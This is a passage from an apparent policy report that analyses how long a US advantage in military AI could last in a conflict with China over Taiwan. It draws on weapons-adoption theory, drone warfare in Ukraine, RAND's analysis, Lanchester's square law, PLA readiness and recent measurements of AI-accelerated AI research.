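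Factories and supply chains respond much more slowly. Even if Congress approves money in a day, a battery industry takes far longer to build, and a war with China would probably cut off imported parts just as demand rose. Rushing production is also risky. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

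People need time to learn to use new equipment, even when others have used it for decades. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine should get F-16 fighters, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived 15 months after the US decision. They took several more months to have much effect, and some crashed in the meantime.

Suppose that the United States needs 48 months in peacetime to field autonomous drones in quantity, with 18 months spent on budgets, contracts and testing and 30 on factories, parts and training. (The split is invented for illustration.) If a war cut the first 18 months to six but left the other 30 unchanged, the total would still be three years, and US forces would have to fight the opening months with roughly the drones they already had. The PLA would be better prepared, since Beijing would know when the war was going to start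 and could order its drones beforehand. Updating a model in Maven, however, might take only days or weeks in a war, so the American lead in software could grow during the fighting, provided the data centres and communications links survived.

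## How long an advantage in weapons lasts once they are in service

An opponent can end an advantage in weapons by copying the weapon or by countering it, and countering is usually quicker. The American advantage in precision strike lasted more than two decades after 1991. In Ukraine, a new way of guiding a drone may work for only weeks or months before the other side counters it. An American advantage in military AI would probably be closer to the Ukrainian case, because most of what AI adds is software, and an opponent can defeat software with decoys or jamming even if its own software is worse.

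### Copying, countering and the exclusive period

Let K be the number of months from the day US forces have a capability in quantity to the day the PLA has a working counter. The exclusive period (E) is then the shorter of K and the fielded lead (F):

E = min(F, K).

Suppose US forces field better targeting software and F is 13 months, as in the previous section's example, but the PLA learns to fool the software with decoys after six months. E is then six months. A longer lead in models would not help, because E would still be six months even if F doubled to 26.

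US forces can restore the advantage by fielding a new generation of weapons that the old counter doesn't stop. If they field one every G months and each gives an advantage for E months, the advantage is continuous only if E is at least G. Otherwise, it exists for E/G of the time. The numbers in the table are invented.

| F | K | G | E | Share of the time with an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 12 | 6 | half |
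| 26 | 6 | 12 | 6 | half |
| 13 | 6 | 6 | 6 | all |
| 13 | 18 | 12 | 13 | all |

Google has met this condition in business. By the time competitors got an open-source version of its system for processing huge amounts of data, Google had already moved on to the next generation (Grossman and Goldman, *From Data to Victory*, 2026).

The calculation assumes that each counter works completely, but against only one generation of the software. A decoy that looks exactly like a troopship on radar might fool every later version too. If the PLA learned about the software before US forces had it in quantity, it could also start work on a counter sooner, which would shorten K.

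A counter cancels the opponent's benefit from a weapon, but a country that wants the same ability still has to build the weapon, as *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) explains. This hardly matters to a PLA trying to cross the strait, because it mainly needs its troopships to survive. Chinese software as good as Maven would help the PLA find American ships, but it wouldn't hide the troopships.

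### Three theories of how military technology spreads

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in his adoption-capacity theory that a military innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive, if it has no commercial use, or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Even the country that invents a weapon can fail to reorganise. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was committed to battleships and saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The United States and Japan changed naval warfare by using carriers as mobile airfields.

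Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. Training an algorithm can take a lot of computing power, but running it takes much less, and software is easy to pass on. He therefore expected military AI based on commercial products to spread quickly and give only short leads. He expected longer leads in software with no civilian equivalent, such as programs that coordinate a whole battle, and in expensive hardware. The short gap between closed models and those anyone can download fits his prediction about commercial AI.

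Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, think that copying weapons has become much harder. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. A tiny mistake in the components or the code can ground the aircraft, and much of the knowledge needed to avoid such mistakes exists only in the experience of large teams. The United States had this problem when it tried to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads. Few records of the process had survived and most of the experts had left, so reproducing it took ten years and more than $90 million.

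On this theory, AI-enabled aircraft and ships should take decades to copy, and Gilli and Gilli expect autonomy to make copying harder still. Software alone should spread faster, but a stolen targeting program would be of little use until the thief had connected it to its own sensors, weapons and data. The theory is about F, though, and has much less to do with K. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs about $1 million or less, while an American aircraft carrier costs over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli agreed that counters are often much cheaper than the weapons they are meant to defeat.

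Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that spreading a technology widely matters more than inventing it. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, compare AI to electricity, which took many decades to change communications, fortifications, transport and the control of guns. Electricity gave the largest advantage to armed forces that could draw on a strong civilian industry. Russian forces pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904, but they benefited much less from electricity than British forces did because Russia's electrical industry was so weak.

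If AI works in the same way, a lasting advantage would come from many small improvements in supply, intelligence, communications and manufacturing rather than from any single program or drone. An opponent could not copy or counter all of these improvements at once. This would favour the United States if Ding is right that it spreads key technologies better than China does, as he told The Wire China. But Ding and Dafoe also estimate that AI's full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s, far too late to deter an attack this decade. Their timetable already looks too slow for some uses, since Claude has helped to choose targets in a war, but it may be about right for improvements that depend on retraining people and rebuilding factories.

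### Precision strike and stealth since 1991

Precision strike means finding a target from far away and hitting it with a guided weapon. This requires satellites or aircraft to find the target, something to launch the weapon from, and people trained to make the parts work together. The 1991 Gulf War showed how effective American precision strike was. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, scored countries on eight of the technologies involved, from satellites to submarines, and found that the United States had held a strong lead since at least the late 1980s. Few countries could afford all the parts or had the organisation to combine them.

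The United States could decisively outmatch regional opponents for over two decades after the Cold War, according to *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (Work and Grant, 2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security. In 2014 the Pentagon began its "Third Offset", a search for technologies that could make up for recent Chinese and Russian advances (RAND, 2021). The advantage lasted about 23 years if counted from 1991 to 2014. The end date is rough, since the advantage eroded gradually and the Pentagon presumably took some time to react.

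China ended the American lead mainly by finding ways to counter it. Horowitz and Schwartz's statistics suggest that the size of the lead discouraged some countries from trying to match it, and many looked for ways around it instead. The PLA studied how US forces fight and planned how to offset their strengths. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said in the interview *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019) that China consistently tries to build weapons that outrange American ones, so that its forces can fire before US forces are close enough to do so. China's missiles are also precision weapons with their own network of sensors, so China copied the American idea without having to reproduce any particular American weapon.

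China did try to copy American stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. The American F-22 entered service in 2005. China had begun work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Even so, the J-20 entered service only in late 2016, according to *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick 2026), or in 2017, according to Gilli and Gilli. That was 11 or 12 years after the F-22, and by then the United States had also brought a newer stealth fighter, the F-35, into service.

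Older weapons were much easier to copy. Imperial Germany matched Britain's revolutionary battleship, the Dreadnought, within three to five years, and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years.

In 2019 Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22, largely because of its weak engines and design flaws that made it easier to detect. Their explanation of why copying takes so long still looks right, but their forecast that China would not catch up any time soon looks weaker now. China had built about 50 J-20s by the end of 2019. By mid-2024 it had about 195 in service, slightly more than America's 185 F-22s. If that counts as having the aircraft in quantity, F was about 19 years. Andreas Rupprecht, a longtime observer of Chinese military aviation, thinks China had taken delivery of around 500 by mid-2026, and the newer ones have Chinese engines.

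The J-20 may still not match the F-22, and the United States also has F-35s, though many of them are far from Taiwan. In early 2025 an American general predicted that by 2027 China would have five modern stealth fighters for every three that the United States keeps west of the international date line. China may not trail in the next generation of fighters. It began testing two new designs in December 2024, and the Pentagon thinks they could enter service by 2035, according to FlightGlobal.

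Two decades is probably the most that a similar advantage could last today. China was a poor country in 1991, with a military budget of $23 billion, and by 2017 it was spending ten times as much. After the first J-20 entered service, China took only about eight years to build a fleet larger than the F-22's, so the slow part was learning to build the aircraft, which China won't have to do again for an AI-enabled drone or missile.

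### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The contest in Ukraine moves much faster, and both armies have to keep improving their drones and defences to avoid falling behind. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, describes such contests with the "Red Queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Small attack drones at first depended on a radio link to their pilots, and Russian jamming cut the link as the drones approached their targets. Ukraine responded with "pixel lock", which Grossman and Goldman describe. The pilot selects a tank in the camera image while the drone is still outside jamming range. Onboard software then finds the same patch of pixels in each new image and steers the drone into the tank. Expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s, but mass-produced drones can now use it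 too, so they need no radio link for the last part of their flight.

Neither army publishes the dates of these moves, so the length of each round is an estimate. Ukraine can approve a new uncrewed system in as little as two weeks. A software update or new radio frequency can reach the front almost as soon as it is ready, while a new jammer or guidance chip has to be manufactured first. K is therefore probably a few weeks for software changes and a few months for equipment changes.

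Russia ended the advantage of the radio-controlled drones by countering them, without needing to copy them. Copying a cheap drone is also quick. LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed, took less than a year to reach combat, while China needed about two decades to develop the J-20 stealth fighter.

Countermeasures in Ukraine rarely stop a weapon completely. By Davis's figures, one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small attack drones. Even if only one drone in ten hits its target, that money buys 13 hits. This is why Gilli and Gilli misjudged drones in 2019, when they told Gady that simple countermeasures severely limited the drones of the time and that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away. They were right about the countermeasures, but by late 2024 Ukraine could build four million drones a year, enough to keep attacking even if it lost most of them.

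A side that loses its advantage in quality can make up for it by using more weapons. If a countermeasure cuts the share of drones that hit from 80 percent to 10 percent, the side using them needs eight times as many for the same result. Ukraine can replace lost drones from its own factories and by land from its neighbours, but Taiwan might have to fight mostly with the drones already on the island.

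### Whether AI-enabled forces will follow the slow case or the fast one

The best argument for a long advantage is that the PLA could not study American software in peacetime the way Russia studies Ukrainian drones. Russian engineers can see which drones get through, take apart the wreckage and try a new jammer the next day. PLA engineers would have to guess how secret targeting software works, and they could never be sure that their decoys had fooled it. Copying the software would also be slow. Grossman and Goldman stress that a model is useful only if an armed force has the right data and computing infrastructure and has built the model into its operations. Many projects fail at one of these steps. The PLA can download a good model, but it would still lack Maven's data feeds and the experience of Maven's users.

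This protection would weaken quickly once fighting started, because every strike would give the PLA evidence about what worked. K might fall from a year or two in peacetime to weeks.

The advantage may be short-lived because the PLA doesn't have to understand a model to defeat it. It can jam the links that carry the data, fill the strait with decoys or attack the data centres. Grossman and Goldman point out that an adversary can attack any stage of the process, from collecting data to using the results. They also argue that a good enough model, properly deployed, often matters more than the newest one. For example, smaller specialised models found some of the same serious software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The PLA could use such models to find and repair flaws in its own networks, which would stop American attacks that relied on those flaws.

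The fast case is the better guide to how long an advantage from AI software would last. That advantage lasts only until the PLA has a counter, which could take one to three months in a war. Ships, aircraft and missiles will still take years to copy, and a submarine that is hard to find will stay hard to find even when its software is out of date.

How often US forces can update their software then matters more than the size of their lead. Replacing the model in Maven took them up to four and a half months. If the PLA needed two months to counter each version, updates at that pace would give US forces an advantage about 44 percent of the time. At the Pentagon's target of 30 days, the advantage would be continuous if every update defeated the latest counter. A lead in models could help US forces write and test updates faster. It would help much less against a counter that China can mass-produce,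 such as thousands of floating decoys.

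## What the advantage would have to achieve in the strait

To stop an invasion, US and Taiwanese forces would have to find the crossing fleet, sink enough of it in the first days, and meanwhile survive Chinese missile attacks. To defeat a blockade, they would have to keep cargo reaching Taiwan for months. Better AI could help with all four tasks, but most of all with finding the fleet. The others depend more on missiles, interceptors, merchant ships and a president's willingness to use force. How large an AI advantage the defenders need also depends on how many weapons each side can bring to the strait and how well the PLA fights.

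### Finding the fleet

The US would find it hard to tell which vessels in a crowded strait carried troops, though it would not need AI to notice hundreds of ships loading them in Chinese ports. Many of the vessels would be civilian. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) describes how China has modified civilian ferries so that amphibious armoured vehicles can drive off them into the sea. From a distance, a ferry carrying these vehicles looks much like any other. The PLA has also practised with civilian landing craft, which China has in large numbers.

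Software could compare radar, satellite images and radio signals much faster than human analysts. The PLA is preparing for this with what it calls "counter-AI warfare". *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that PLA troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an opponent's systems, and to swamp battlefield computers with noise.

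As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 vessels in the strait and 100 of them carry troops. Software that recognises 95 of the transports but mistakes a tenth of the other vessels for transports will pick out 185 targets, 90 of them false. Better software that recognises the same 95 but mistakes only 2 percent of the others will pick out 113, 18 of them false. But neither program can identify a ship that no sensor has detected. If the PLA jams the satellites and shoots down the drones, even the better software will have little data to analyse.

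### Sinking enough of it early

The defenders would have little time to stop an invasion. A 2025 paper in Defense Priorities' *Target Taiwan* series argues that once an invasion force had established itself on the island, China would almost certainly capture all of it, even if the fighting was long and losses were heavy. The paper gives little attention to that fighting, so this is closer to an assumption than a finding. The defenders could keep sinking supply ships after a landing, but each ship they sank before it would help them more.

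To continue the example, suppose a transport takes two hits to sink and half the missiles get through, so the defenders have to fire four at each target. The table shows roughly how many of the 100 transports they would sink.

| Software | With 200 missiles | With 400 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes 10 percent of other vessels for transports | 26 | 51 |
| Mistakes 2 percent | 42 | 84 |
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 100 |

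Doubling the number of missiles does as much as replacing mediocre software with perfect software. Better software is still valuable, particularly because the defenders could install it in weeks, while extra missiles take years to build. But once the software makes no mistakes, sinking more ships requires more missiles, or missiles that get through the ships' defenses more often. AI might help with that too, by timing missiles to arrive together from several directions.

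A president would also have to authorize American missile strikes, and might have to decide within a day or two, perhaps before Chinese forces had fired at any Americans. The Chinese fleet would be easiest to hit while it was still in port, but that would mean striking the mainland of a nuclear-armed country. AI could give a president earlier and clearer warning, but it wouldn't make the choice much less frightening.

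### Surviving Chinese missiles

A map in The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) shows that many of the US forces that would defend Taiwan are within range of Chinese missiles. *China's military preparations*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, lists DF-21D and DF-26 missiles that could target aircraft carriers and the bases on Guam, along with bombers, submarines and destroyers that could attack reinforcements. Heath (2025) notes in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* that Chinese forces frequently inflict punishing losses on the Americans in published wargames.

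AI could help US forces move aircraft between airfields before missiles arrive, run convincing decoys and use their interceptors better. Suppose 100 missiles are heading for a base that has 60 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of success. Sixty of the missiles are on course to hit something valuable, and the other 40 will land on decoys or empty ground. If the crews can't tell them apart and fire one interceptor at each of 60 missiles chosen at random, about 31 of the dangerous ones will get through. If software identifies the dangerous ones and the crews fire only at those, about 12 will get through.

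That is a large improvement, but it lasts for only one attack, because the base has no interceptors left when the next 100 missiles arrive. Concrete shelters, spare runways and repair crews would then matter more than the software, and US forces can't improvise those during a war.

### Supplying a blockaded island

In a blockade, AI could plan convoy routes, help Taiwan ration its electricity and steer undersea drones that look for mines. It can't supply tankers, crews, escorts or stored fuel. If Taiwan needs ten tankers a week and shipowners will risk only four, even perfect routing will deliver no more than four.

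A blockade could also outlast the advantage, since the PLA might need only one to three months in wartime to counter new AI software, as estimated in the previous section. Shugart thinks coercion short of an invasion is unlikely to achieve Beijing's political aims. If he is right, a blockade is less dangerous to Taiwan than an invasion, but Beijing might blockade the island anyway, and a lead in AI would do little to discourage it.

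### RAND's four contests

The most systematic study of how AI could change combat is RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), which Burdette and colleagues call a preliminary assessment. It covers war in general and divides it into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against dispersed command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the argument in each.

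AI makes large numbers of cheap weapons more attractive than a few excellent ones. An uncrewed aircraft needs no ejection seat or life support, and because no pilot has to fly it to stay in practice, an air force can store it for years like a missile. A crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. This shift favours China in a long production race. In the strait it also helps Taiwan, because the defenders can use robots to attack ships, while China has to carry soldiers and tanks across in vessels that are slow to replace.

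RAND's researchers expect AI to help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks had already proposed the idea, suggesting that armed forces could add fake artefacts to their genuine signals so that an opponent would never collect clean examples to train its AI on.

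One of RAND's reasons is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. But approximate solutions are often good enough for a defender. RAND's more persuasive reason is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have.

The PLA would hide its transports among ferries and decoys, Taiwan would conceal truck-mounted missile launchers in hills and cities, and American submarines would stay underwater. On balance, concealment probably favours Taiwan, because a launcher can stay hidden until it fires, while the fleet has to sail to one of a limited number of landing sites with decoys that can keep up with it.

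**Central and dispersed command.** RAND's researchers think armed forces will still need mission command, in which senior officers set the objective and local units decide how to reach it, because front-line units and headquarters each know things that the other doesn't. They don't expect one AI general to direct a whole war, or swarms to do without generals. The need for mission command favours the United States and Taiwan if they really do let junior officers decide, but the pilots who waited an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan give reason to doubt that. The PLA could do well as long as a rehearsed landing went to plan, but it would have more trouble once the defenders had sunk some of the ships on which the plan depended.

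**Cyber offence and defence.** An attacker needs to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that a defender has to protect. AI could reduce this imbalance by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws, although the AI systems would themselves become targets. Safer software would make it harder for China to shut down Taiwan's power grid and ports. But it would also protect the PLA's networks, and so remove one of the most direct ways for the United States to use a lead in AI. Replacing all the old software would take years, so for now the American lead in hacking probably matters more than the improvement in defence.

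Burdette and colleagues advise US forces to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Very little of this requires the best model. A force could build cheap drones, run decoys and let junior officers make decisions with models that were six months old, and having the newest models would not ensure that it did any of these things.

### The Lanchester square law

The contest between quantity and quality has a standard mathematical model, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed around the First World War. It assumes that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units firing at it. If *A* and *B* are the numbers on each side, and *a* and *b* are the lethality of a single unit (how quickly it destroys enemy units), then

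d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle, as a lecture on air combat from the University of Oxford explains. The side with more fighting strength, meaning lethality times the square of its numbers, therefore wins. Numbers are squared because doubling a side's aircraft doubles both its firepower and the number of targets the enemy must destroy.

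In RAND's example, 300 excellent autonomous fighters meet 950 simpler ones. Each of the 300 is nine times as lethal, so their strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000. The simpler force has a strength of 950² = 902,500, so it wins. If the two forces fought to the end, about 304 of the simpler aircraft would survive (the square root of the difference, 92,500). The simpler force would have lost 646 aircraft to destroy 300, or a little over two for each one.

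ScienceBlog's figure of nine enemies killed for every one of the better aircraft lost would hold only while the two sides had equal numbers. Against 950 opponents, the better aircraft start by killing fewer than three for every loss, and the ratio gets worse as the battle goes on.

A ninefold edge therefore makes up for odds of only three to one. Four to one requires an edge of 16, and five to one requires 25. RAND bases its figure on the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War, which its researchers estimate was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would therefore have been enough to match it.

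They think this is probably about as large an edge as anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent. If so, no lead in AI would let American aircraft beat more than three times as many Chinese aircraft in an open fight. But that limit depends heavily on one old aircraft. If an American program found a flaw shared by every Chinese drone, the US could exceed the limit, at least until the PLA fixed the flaw.

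Cost matters even more than these odds suggest. By RAND's estimate, 300 J-20s cost as much as 1,410 robotic fighters. Each J-20 would have to be 22 times as lethal as a robotic fighter to hold off that many. This is a strong argument for buying robotic aircraft, and it applies equally to China and the United States.

### Where the law fails

The square law assumes that all units fight from the start and that each can see and hit any enemy. If the 950 simpler aircraft arrive in two groups of 475, the 300 better aircraft defeat the first group and then the second, and about 200 of them survive. Near Taiwan, the disadvantage of arriving in groups would usually help China, which has many airfields close by, while American aircraft would have to come from more distant bases, possibly in waves.

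Hidden forces don't follow the law either. If neither side can see its targets and both fire into areas where they think the enemy is, having more units also means more of them get hit. Strength is then lethality times number, without the square. The 300 better aircraft have a strength of 2,700 against 950 and win with almost two thirds of their force intact, whereas they lose if both sides can see each other. Seeing an enemy who can't see you is better still, so AI that helps US forces hide and find targets may be worth more than AI that makes each weapon deadlier.

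Missile exchanges happen in bursts. Suppose ten ships each fire eight missiles at ten similar ships, spread evenly among them, and two hits sink a ship. If each target can stop six missiles, two get through to each and all ten ships sink. If each can stop eight, none gets through. A small improvement in defence can therefore save a whole fleet, or make no difference if the enemy has enough missiles to overwhelm it. The side that finds the other and fires first may also sink ships before they can fire back, which the square law doesn't allow for.

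Finally, the square law assumes that each side is trying to destroy the other's forces, but the defenders only need to sink the transports. It is more useful for analyzing the fight for control of the air and sea around the fleet than the attack on the fleet itself.

### Who can build more

China has the stronger position in most kinds of production. It dominates the world drone market and could presumably build far more drones in a war than Ukraine does. It is also learning how to use them. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar 2026) traces how the PLA turns lessons from Ukraine into training, purchases and changes to its units. China is also rapidly expanding its missile forces, according to Shugart. A US Navy slide that became public in 2023 put the capacity of China's shipyards at more than 200 times that of American ones, though most of the Chinese yards build commercial ships.

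A companion paper from Defense Priorities points out that the US Navy still has far more tonnage than China's and is well ahead in nuclear submarines. The submarines are the more useful advantage. Total tonnage is a poor guide to a war over Taiwan, because the US fleet is spread around the world and its carriers would have to come within range of Chinese missiles.

US commanders hope to make up for having fewer ships with uncrewed weapons. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold off an invasion for about a month while other forces arrived. The plan called for thousands of drones in the air and on and under the water. There seems to be no public figure for how many the Pentagon now intends to have there, and the shortfall in Replicator, the Pentagon's drone program, suggests that any such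 plan could fall behind schedule.

Money may no longer be the main obstacle. If the Pentagon spent a tenth of the $54 billion it has requested for autonomous warfare on drones at $100,000 each, it could buy 54,000. Suppose China had 150,000 comparable drones. In an open fight, the American ones would need an edge of about eight, close to RAND's limit. If American factories delivered only a fifth of the order, the edge would have to be about 190, which no plausible lead in AI could provide. (The Chinese number is invented, and American drones could do their job by sinking transports without beating China's drones first.)

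### How well the PLA would fight

China hasn't fought a major war since its border conflict with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago, in which it did relatively poorly, according to *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma 2026). The article reports on *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a November study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study draws on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India, Australia and the Philippines who had dealt with the PLA directly.

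They conclude that the PLA has improved in almost every area but could have serious problems in a war. Its units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who could disagree or react slowly in combat. Beijing has purged many senior commanders and may not have chosen their replacements for their ability to fight. Corruption may have led to defective weapons and false training records. The PLA could also struggle to get its services to fight together and to hit targets it had not planned for.

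Some of the weaknesses in the study matter more for Taiwan than others. The PLA's trouble supplying forces far from home matters less, because Taiwan is close to the Chinese coast. Its difficulty with unplanned targets is more important, because American ships and Taiwanese missile launchers would keep moving. Its weakness in submarine warfare, which Jones and colleagues call an "Achilles' heel", matters most, because an invasion fleet that can't find submarines is in great danger from them.

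Shugart had warned in August against relying on such weaknesses. He was replying mainly to Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who had argued that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. Blair's main reason was that the Chinese navy has too few amphibious ships. Shugart answers that Blair leaves out the civilian ferries and landing craft, and the barges that China has built to unload vehicles without a port. China has also hardened dozens of air bases. Shugart agrees that an invasion would be enormously difficult, but thinks that China may already have a credible path to success, even if success would be far from assured.

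CSIS and Shugart disagree less than they seem to, because a force can have every weakness in the CSIS study and still land enough troops, especially if its opponent runs out of missiles. The interviews also come from peacetime encounters, which are weak evidence of how crews would behave under fire. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a wide range of opinion among other specialists, with those at one end holding that the PLA can't overcome its cultural and organisational problems. Shugart's argument is stronger than Blair's, because Blair's depends on a shortage that China has spent years finding ways around.

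### How PLA weakness lowers the advantage needed

If the PLA fights less well than its equipment allows, US forces need less help from AI. Suppose China has twice as many units in an open fight, and units on both sides are equally lethal judged by equipment alone. Under Lanchester's square law, each US unit must then be four times as effective as a Chinese unit for the United States to break even. The table shows how much of that fourfold advantage AI would have to provide in some invented cases.

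| How the PLA performs | Edge needed from AI |
|---|---|
| As well as its equipment suggests | 4 |
| A quarter of its units never reach the fight | 2.3 |
| Its units are half as lethal as expected | 2 |
| Both | 1.1 |

Problems that keep units out of the battle, such as broken equipment or confused orders, are especially damaging because the law squares the number of units. If a quarter of its units can't fight, the PLA loses 44 percent of its fighting strength. In the last row, an AI advantage of about 10 percent would be enough, and the United States might have that already. The same reasoning applies to American problems, such as a ship's captain who won't switch on new software.

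AI could also help the PLA with some of these weaknesses. The PLA's journals put most emphasis on faster targeting, one of the areas where CSIS expects it to struggle. Within a few years, better software might help Chinese forces find moving ships, but it can't make a purged general's replacement competent or repair a missile with defective parts.

The PLA's weakness in submarine warfare does the most to reduce the AI advantage the United States would need. If the PLA can't reliably find submarines or undersea drones, they can get close to a troopship without the world's best AI, provided they are in the area before the fleet sails and have enough torpedoes and mines. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States and its allies speed up production of cheap undersea drones that can lay mines, gather intelligence and attack ships.

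## When a short lead could become decisive by itself

The estimates so far assume that AI research continues at a fairly steady pace. If AI took over the research, a lead of a few months could grow into years' worth of progress before China caught up. US forces could then have far better software for some months, possibly good enough to wreck an invasion. But they would have few extra missiles by then, and China would still have its nuclear weapons.

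### Five premises

The argument that a few months could be enough runs as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Research speeds up, so the leading country pulls away from its rivals.
3. The leader's AI designs better weapons, cyberattacks and factories.
4. These reach the leader's armed forces before a rival catches up.
5. They overcome the rival's deterrent, including its nuclear weapons.

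Aschenbrenner defends the first two in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects to match expert AI researchers. Data centres could soon run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers, and later at up to 100 times human speed. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year. He thinks the automated researchers could fit ten years of that progress into one, which would make algorithms 100,000 times as efficient. Advances in robotics and weapons would follow. He compares this leap to the hydrogen bomb, which came seven years after the first atom bombs and was about a thousand times as powerful.

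Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research effort to make research only ten times as fast, because the new researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. He also accepts that any work AI can't do would hold up the rest. If AI did 70 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 30 percent at their old speed, research would go only 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3). A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90 percent.

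Others have since made parts of the same case. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the intellectual work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. It predicts that once AI outperforms human researchers, many new technologies will follow in rapid succession, including automated militaries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion*, Amodei has suggested that AI systems that help build smarter ones could give the United States a lasting technological advantage over China.

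### How much AI is speeding up AI research

In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The figure is one of the indicators the company introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from general instructions while a person supervised.

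Claude's share of the work rose quickly, from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent. But Anthropic's own model did the rating, and it rated none of the work as done entirely by Claude. The 26 percent also doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a small team from METR, the group that tests AI agents, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence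 also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than most military work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions largely because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 percent chance. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods give dates for this between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on data from the same company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

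Doubling the pace of progress is still far short of a tenfold increase. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers' own work would have to go about five times as fast to double overall progress, because much else would not speed up. If that relationship held at higher speeds, which is this report's extrapolation and not Redwood's, tenfold progress would require work about 210 times as fast. A hundred million fast automated researchers might achieve that, but today's Claude clearly doesn't. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

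### Why faster research may not widen the gap

The first premise is now partly true and research has sped up, but there is much less evidence that the United States is pulling away from China. METR examined one American company, and nobody seems to have published a similar study of a Chinese one. If American research ran at twice its old pace for a year while Chinese research didn't speed up, a lead of 4.5 months would grow to 16.5 months of progress at China's pace. But Chinese developers also use AI in their research, so they would probably get some of the same acceleration a few months later.

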